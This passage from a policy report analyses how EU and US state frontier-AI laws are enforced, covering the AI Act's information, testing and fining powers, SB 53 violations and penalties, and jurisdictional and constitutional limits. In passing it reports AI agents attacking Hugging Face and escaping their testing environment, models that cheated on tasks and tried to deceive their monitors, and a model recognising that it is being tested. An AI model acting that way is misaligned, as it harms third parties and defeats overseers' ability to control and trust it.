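The EU rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research might not be covered, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the risks of internal use.

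### Questions, tests, withdrawal and fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

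If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach a model) or through other technical means, including source code. The procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), extend this power to the model's weights, the computers that host it and any access the developer gives its own employees. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model.

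The Commission can require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. This would prevent the developer from reading their questions, but the model could still recognize that it is being tested.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer or had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, and the developer can object to an appointment. The regulator chooses the examiner, which is the important difference from the Illinois audit.

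Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can face a fine. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

The clause lets the Commission ask for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer skipped a risk assessment, the Commission could try to fine it, but might have to test the model before it could demand better safeguards.

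In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act. California officials proposed a similar shutdown order in November, but theirs would depend on the danger and not on an apparent violation. A developer might challenge the European power in court, because it appears only in the procedural rules and not in the articles on the Commission's powers. A Commission order would apply only to the EU market, so the model could keep running in the United States.

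The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every offense.

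To fine a developer, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of about ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

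### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the detail, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for developers of systemic-risk models, safety and security.

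Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta had not as of May 2026, according to Christoph. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said such a company can expect more requests for information than a signatory. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

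The Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the act itself. CSIS reads the act as making outside testing optional, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough.

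The Code also defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to property. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt. If the five-day period began on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the company had until July 25 to report it.

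### The record since August

The AI Office has mostly supervised developers by talking to them. The Commission describes technical discussions as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an official question-and-answer page, and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public.

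The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and the training data summaries they had failed to publish.

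On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon about the questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The office was still analyzing the answers to its August questions.

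California's Attorney General has had similar difficulty getting a full account of OpenAI's incidents. Even a regulator that can demand records can't get a record of something the developer never noticed. Testing the models would give the Commission its own evidence, but in September it was still building secure environments for the tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Too weak or too demanding?

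Critics have long said that the AI Office is too small. In early 2025, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called it "massively understaffed", with about 85 employees, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the act. By June 2026, the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The following month, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people.

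The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These accounts don't include a budget for supervising models. If each position cost $250,000, as California's Justice Department forecast for its own AI work, 40 staff would cost about $10 million a year.

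That may not be enough. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organization, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's other work is growing too. Amendments to the act made the office responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models, and since December 2 it has helped enforce a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

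The lack of fines is weak evidence that the office is timid. The Commission opened cases against several large online platforms soon after it gained powers over them under the Digital Services Act, and none led to a fine in the first year. But Christoph warns that if the dialogues with AI developers end in vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation. A completed model evaluation would be a better sign of the office's capacity than a quick fine.

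Companies, by contrast, argued that the Code's requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the Code's work on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both have a point, because the act doesn't clearly require outside evaluators, but a regulator that has yet to test a model itself needs someone other than the developer to do it. Providing access to model weights is a more serious burden, because each additional person with access is another way the weights could be stolen. The July rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission's own staff would need equally strong ones.

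### The states' powers compared

| Power | European Commission | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which models exist | Developers must notify it of models above 10^25 operations | New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement; California has no register |
| Demand records | Whenever it needs them to assess compliance | Mainly through an attorney general's investigation |
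| Test a model with internal access | Yes | No |
| Take a model off the market for safety reasons | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Have outsiders examine the developer | Through its own appointed experts, and through the Code for signatories | Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for a repeat in New York and Illinois |

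These differences are written into law, so the states would need new legislation to remove most of them. Illinois is ahead in one respect, because its audit will happen every year whether or not an official has doubts about the company.

A state could pay for a unit as large as the Commission's but would have the same trouble finding specialists. California officials are much closer to the main developers than the Commission is, so they could more easily interview engineers or read documents at a company's offices. The Commission can test a model from Brussels, but the AI Act's articles on its powers over models don't mention entering a developer's premises.

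### Could a state use the European filings?

A state couldn't get the Commission's files just by asking for them. *Article 55* makes confidential the information that developers supply about their safety duties, and the July rules restrict the release of business secrets from formal proceedings. SB 53 doesn't let California accept a European report in place of the one it requires, since the Office of Emergency Services can designate only a federal standard as a substitute.

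A state would do better to get the filings from the developer. The confidentiality rules protect the company's information and don't appear to prevent the company from giving a state copies of its own filings. An attorney general could subpoena everything a developer had sent the AI Office about a particular incident. New York's office could probably go further and require copies by regulation. The notices about compute would be especially useful, because a developer approaching 10^26 operations should already have told the Commission when it passed 10^25. The notice might not give the final total, but the state could use it to identify which developer to ask.

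European filings would be a poor substitute for state filings because they might omit models that a company uses only for internal research. They would be most useful for comparison, as the crash reports were in the Cruise case. If a developer told the Commission that a model's escape was a serious cybersecurity breach but reported nothing to California, investigators could ask why. The company might have a good reason, since the Code covers more incidents than SB 53.

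## How would a violation be proved and punished?

Investigators can ask about a difference between two filings, but an attorney general has to prove a specific violation in court to win a penalty. SB 53 lists four kinds of violation and limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. By early December 2026, no state had announced a lawsuit for penalties under a frontier AI law. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws.

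### What the Attorney General must prove

The state must first show that the defendant is a large frontier developer, so the parties could dispute training compute or an affiliate's revenue before reaching any question about safety. The state must then prove one of the four violations in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty clause of SB 53. As in most civil cases, it must show that its account is more likely true than not.

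| Violation | What the state must prove | Useful evidence | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required document | The document was due, and it is missing or leaves out something the law requires | The company's website and the state's own files | The law did not cover the company, or the document was complete |
| Failing to report an incident | The event was a critical safety incident, the company discovered it, and the deadline passed | Activity logs, security alerts and staff messages | The event did not meet the definition |
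| Making a false or misleading statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and concerned catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Internal test results that contradict the statement | The company made the statement in good faith, and it was reasonable |
| Not following its own safety framework | The framework required something, and the company did not do it | Dated versions of the framework, test records and minutes of release decisions | The framework did not require it |

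The penalty clause doesn't mention intent, so even an accidental breach may count, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. The good-faith defense applies only to statements, according to the text of the act in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company must have made the statement honestly, and the statement must have been reasonable under the circumstances.

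Suppose a company relies on an outside laboratory's word and announces that it completed every test in its framework, but the laboratory had mixed up two models and never tested the new one. The announcement would be false, but the company could probably use the good-faith defense. If an employee had pointed out the mix-up the day before the announcement, the executives might still have believed the laboratory, but they would struggle to show that their belief was reasonable. In both cases, the state could still seek a penalty for the missing test, because good faith is no defense to a breach of the framework.

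### Vague promises are hard to break

A precise framework makes the state's case much easier. If a developer promises to give every model 200 hacking tasks and to add account monitoring before releasing any model that completes more than 40, the state needs only the model's score, the date monitoring began and the release date. A promise to "test for cyber risks and apply suitable safeguards" would require an expert to testify that the safeguards were unsuitable, and the developer will call its own expert to dispute that.

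The state could argue that a very vague framework is not a "compliant document". This argument would work against a framework that never mentions capability thresholds, which SB 53 requires developers to address. It would probably fail against one that covered all ten topics in general terms, since the law sets no minimum level of detail.

Courts would also have to decide how to read an ambiguous promise. In contract disputes, they often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and applying that rule here would help the state. A developer facing a penalty would reply that it was entitled to fair notice of what the law required. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally, but it has no rule for interpreting a framework that a company wrote.

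A developer can also change its promises. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so a company accused of ignoring a commitment might say it had dropped the commitment internally the week before. Investigators would then need records showing when the company approved the change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these questions came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

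The Midas Project said OpenAI had breached the framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, which is behavior the developer did not intend, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. It said the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

OpenAI said it had complied. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. The company said it would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

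Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state could question whether the model really lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy. It relied on substitutes, including the TerminalBench benchmark, and cited the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

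According to the system card, the US government's AI testing center found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. A state lawyer could cite this as further evidence, but OpenAI could answer that persistence on a set task is different from the autonomy its framework addresses. Without a defined threshold, neither side could settle the point with a test score.

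If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have trouble claiming it had them. It was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and the system card says such monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. A case would therefore depend mostly on what the framework meant.

The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI broke its framework. Good faith is no defense to that claim, and the company's admission of ambiguity would help the state. The Attorney General could also argue that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to comply, but that claim looks weaker because the company published its interpretation on the day of the release. Internal emails could matter to both claims, since they might show whether OpenAI had always intended to require both conditions or thought of the second only after seeing the test results.

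The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards (Fortune, 2026). No official has publicly said whether the February release broke the law.

### The size of the fines

If the state had won that case, the maximum penalty for a single violation would have been $1 million. Earlier proposals were much tougher.

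| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois act | $1 million | $3 million |
| RAISE Act, before the amendment | $10 million | $30 million |
| Early drafts of SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor | 30% of that cost |

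*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the cuts brought New York closer to California. Under the early drafts of California's SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to develop would have faced the same penalty limits as under New York's first version, $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion model, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

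A company that cares only about money will obey the law if:

fine × chance of being caught > gain from breaking the law

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose it skips a two-week safety test that its framework requires, releases a model early, and earns 5% more revenue during those two weeks, a gain of about $77 million. If the state discovers one such breach in ten, the expected fine is $100,000.

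Better detection would not solve the problem, since even a company that was certain to be caught would still gain $76 million. New York's original $10 million limit would not solve it either. At the same one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $770 million. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough, because it would allow a fine of $1.2 billion for this company.

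Suppose instead that a developer fails to publish a transparency report that would cost $200,000 to prepare. Anyone can see that the report isn't on the company's website, so the developer would probably be caught, and a $1 million fine would far exceed the savings. The present penalties therefore work fairly well for making developers publish required documents, but poorly for deterring profitable breaches that outsiders can't see.

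Developers can also face costs beyond fines. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Its review of past training and testing data used about 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Two days of that review cost as much as SB 53's maximum fine, and 90 days at that rate would cost $45 million.

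Those costs give developers a reason to keep control of their agents, but a company that skips a test avoids them if no accident follows. It may still face legal bills and lose customers if the state sues. A ruling that it broke its framework could also help people who sue over harm that the skipped test might have prevented.

### What counts as one violation?

The total penalty could be much larger than $1 million if a court finds several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a developer skips a required test on four models and claims in all four transparency reports that it followed its framework, the state could count the four skipped tests and four false statements as eight violations and ask for up to $8 million. The developer could argue that it made one decision to drop the test and should pay for one violation.

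Counting violations by the day would raise the total much faster, to as much as $90 million for a safeguard that was missing for 90 days. But New York's act expressly sets a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement, and SB 53 has no such wording, so a developer could argue that California's legislators did not intend a daily fine. Violations could also be counted by the number of users, which seems to suit a misleading public statement better than a missed test.

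California courts have multiplied small per-violation penalties into large totals under consumer-protection law. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and about 240,000 violations remained after the appeal. The state could argue by analogy to such cases, but a judge might hesitate to multiply a $1 million penalty in the same way.

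### Could a court stop a release?

A fine also comes too late to prevent harm from a dangerous model. SB 53's chapter on developers' safety duties does not give the Attorney General a specific power to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The act's whistleblower section does allow an employee who suffers retaliation to ask for a temporary injunction, which the company cannot suspend by appealing.

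SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, which generally includes breaking another statute, and allows injunctions. The state could argue that releasing a model without a promised test would be an unlawful practice and ask a judge to block the release until the developer ran the test. To decide whether to block the release before a trial, the judge would consider how likely the state was to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

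Such an order would probably be narrow. SB 53 doesn't require a model to be safe, so once the developer had run the test and followed the rest of its framework, the state would have little basis under that law for keeping the model off the market. The Attorney General would also need to learn of the breach in time. Developers may publish the transparency report on the day of release, so unless an employee warned the state, the model might be available before state officials could read about its tests. A judge could then order the company to withdraw it, unless the company had published the weights.

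Early drafts of SB 1047 would have gone further by allowing a judge to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That condition ruled out such orders for paperwork violations. A developer that filed a certification a week late should not lose a model that cost $100 million, and if an appeals court later overturned a deletion order, the developer would have to train the model again. A shutdown is easier to reverse, but it can interrupt the work of every business that uses the model.

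However, evidence of imminent danger may arrive late or not at all. If a company refused to test whether a new model could help make a pathogen, for instance, the state would struggle to prove that the threat was imminent. A temporary order keeping the model off the market until the company tested it would suit that case better than deletion, and the state would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

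### The suits under consumer-protection law

California is seeking court orders as well as money in its November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit was the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state wants OpenAI ordered to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

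The first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, includes an allegation of fraudulent practices. To prove this, the state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular customer believed them and lost money. According to the Associated Press, California alleges that OpenAI promised careful testing while it developed models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. Vague language could protect the company too, since a court may treat "we take safety seriously" as a general boast rather than a factual claim.

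The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to CBS News.

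These claims avoid some of SB 53's main obstacles, because the state doesn't have to prove how much compute OpenAI used or that the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. But judges have little experience applying nuisance law to software that attacks a company in another state's data center. OpenAI also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention SB 53, although the state could still cite a breach of it as an unlawful practice.

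The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge can set a lower amount, but the total would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 rate.

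The 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI could bring similar suits. In the coalition's August 4 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the coalition said the company may have broken consumer-protection and data privacy laws. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI laboratories.

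Some states have already sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, asking for an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. Eight states filed similar suits in October. These cases don't involve attacks by AI agents, but a state victory in one of them could help establish that states can sue over a developer's safety promises.

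On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge would probably find it much easier to order one company to fix a testing environment than to stop all five from building new models.

### The case for modest penalties

The best argument for low fines is that developers write their own frameworks. If breaking a promise could cost $300 million, a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. Under a $1 million limit, the company might commit to an exact test and threshold. Higher fines would therefore work better if the state also set a minimum standard that developers could not weaken by rewriting their frameworks.

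The law is also new, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that its terms can support competing readings. A company that made a reasonable mistake about an untested rule doesn't deserve a ruinous penalty. Legislators may also find it easier to pass a modest law and strengthen it later. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that when Illinois' governor signed that state's act, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning.

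California's dependence on AI investment could also make officials reluctant to punish a serious violation. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Officials' possible reluctance is a reason to put firm penalties in the law before a case arises.

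Supporters of low fines also worry that large penalties may discourage companies from writing down their problems or reporting incidents that could reveal a broken promise. That is a good reason to reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own breach, but not for one that hides an incident, because failing to report it is itself the violation.

The same fine also burdens a smaller company more than a larger one. A $30 million fine would be 6% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns $40 billion. Legislators could keep the $1 million limit for honest mistakes and set the limit for knowingly false statements and concealed incidents as a percentage of revenue. At 1%, the smaller company could be fined up to $5 million for hiding an incident, and the larger one up to $400 million.

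## How far does a state's authority reach?

A state can collect a penalty from a developer only if its courts have authority over the developer, which requires a connection between it and the state. The US Constitution also limits state laws that burden trade between states or force companies to speak. The frontier laws could survive if a court struck down one duty or ruled that one distant developer was outside the state's authority, but Congress could override them entirely.

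### Developers in other states and countries

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model and doesn't specify where. New York's act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In the law firm Crowell & Moring's interpretation (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), these two laws and Illinois's cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would include nearly every major developer in the world.

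California's courts might read SB 53 more narrowly. They presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does. The state's Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) when it refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states.

Even if the statute covers a developer, a court can hear the case only if it has power over the company. A company can face any kind of claim in the state where it has its headquarters. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so California's courts can hear the state's lawsuit against it, even if the computers its agents attacked were elsewhere.

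The leading recent case on companies based elsewhere is *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A Ford Explorer crashed in Montana and killed its driver. Ford had built the car in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, but the US Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed in Montana because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model there. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells subscriptions to Californians is in much the same position. If the developer's transparency report on that model is false, California can probably sue the developer in its own courts.

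A state has a harder time regulating a model that a developer uses only internally. Suppose the Texas developer sells an older model in California but lets only its own staff in Texas use a newer one. The sales might not give California's courts jurisdiction over a claim about the newer model. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that people from other states could not sue the company in California over a drug they had bought and taken elsewhere, even though it sold the same drug to Californians. California could establish jurisdiction much more easily if the researchers who ran the newer model worked in San Francisco.

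A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has made the model available in all three states, but courts often require more than a website that local people can visit to establish jurisdiction. New York's case would be stronger if the developer sold support to businesses there or had a contract with a local hosting company. Even then, the state could penalize the developer for a missing document but could not recall the downloaded copies. The people who run those copies are generally not the model's developer, so they do not have to provide a safety framework.

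A foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a state's lawsuit. If a court had jurisdiction, it could rule against the developer by default, but courts in most countries refuse to enforce another country's fines. The state would have to find assets within its reach, such as money that an American cloud provider owed the company. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem by making foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU. A state could also require a local agent, which would give it someone to serve with legal papers but would not help it collect from a company that refused to appoint one.

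### Do the laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The industry argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected such a general rule, and the industry lost.

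The decision left an older balancing test in place. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep this test. The five justices who voted against the industry disagreed about why its challenge failed. Some thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, and others thought the industry had not shown a substantial burden.

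A developer could argue that its case is stronger than the farmers'. A farmer can raise some pigs in larger pens and send only those to California, but a developer usually trains one model for all its customers and tests it once before release, so it cannot follow California's rules for Californians alone. If three states can set the terms on which a company develops that model, people in the other 47 live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. xAI made a similar argument about a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, xAI objected that the law would apply to an AI system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. xAI also claimed the law failed the *Pike* test.

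The states can reply that the Supreme Court accepted this kind of effect in *Ross*. Many products have one national design, but a state may still set conditions for selling them to its residents. The frontier laws also treat local developers no better than outsiders, and California's local developers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the largest developers were already doing it. The benefit could be large, since a pathogen or cyberattack would spread across state lines.

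The states have the better argument when a model is on sale within their borders, but their position would be weaker if their rules began to contradict each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck could not cross between the two states without changing equipment. The frontier laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a "core regulatory template", so a developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. However, Illinois and California disagree over whether auditors may keep copies of documents, which is closer to the conflict in *Bibb*.

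SB 53 is most vulnerable to a legal challenge where it covers a model with no connection to California. California's pork law applied only to sales in the state, and the Supreme Court distinguished it from an Illinois law that had controlled share purchases between people outside Illinois. New York's act avoids this problem because it has a territorial limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* concludes that this may make the New York act more likely to survive a challenge. California's legislators could copy the limit without losing authority over any developer they could realistically regulate.

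Stronger powers would also impose heavier burdens. An order to shut down a model is far more burdensome than a transparency report, and if it applied worldwide, most of the disruption would fall on people outside California. An order limited to users in the state would be easier to defend, but it would do little against a model that had escaped its developer's control.

### Facts and compelled opinions

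The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. A state may generally compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and does not unduly burden the business.

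Companies have much more protection against laws that make them state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Although the state defended these requirements as transparency rules, the court found them likely unconstitutional because they made companies reveal their views on contested subjects.

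On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to risk reports. Business groups had asked the courts to block two California laws on climate disclosure. The court allowed the state to require data on a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. According to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), a divided panel treated this data as commercial speech because it was factual information about the company's operations that mattered to investors.

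The court reached the opposite conclusion about emissions by suppliers and customers, and about reports on how climate change might affect a company's finances. In the financial reports, companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the court held that these reports forced companies to express subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state had chosen. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still argue the full case.

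A frontier developer's disclosures include facts and predictions:

| Disclosure | Closest comparison | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Data on a company's own emissions | Very little |
| Results of tests the developer has run | Data on a company's own emissions | How much judgment the summary requires |
| Critical safety incident | Data on a company's own emissions | Whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk |
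| Safety framework | Partly factual, partly a statement of opinion | Whether the state may ask when a capability becomes dangerous |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Report on climate-related financial risk | Predictions about what models and users might do |

California has good arguments for the last two. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and publish its own conclusions, even that the risk of a catastrophe is negligible. The law requires the developer to describe assessments it has made and procedures it follows, which are facts about the company. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as any could be.

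But the climate ruling shows that a disclosure law needs more than a good purpose. The state lost partly because it had no evidence that the disputed reports would reduce emissions, so it should start collecting evidence that safety disclosures change what developers do, such as cases where a developer added a test after outside researchers criticized its framework. The court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring reports. By the same reasoning, requiring developers to secure their model weights might raise fewer free-speech problems than requiring them to publish their opinion of the danger. Disclosure laws can be harder to defend under the First Amendment, even though legislators chose them because they seemed less intrusive.

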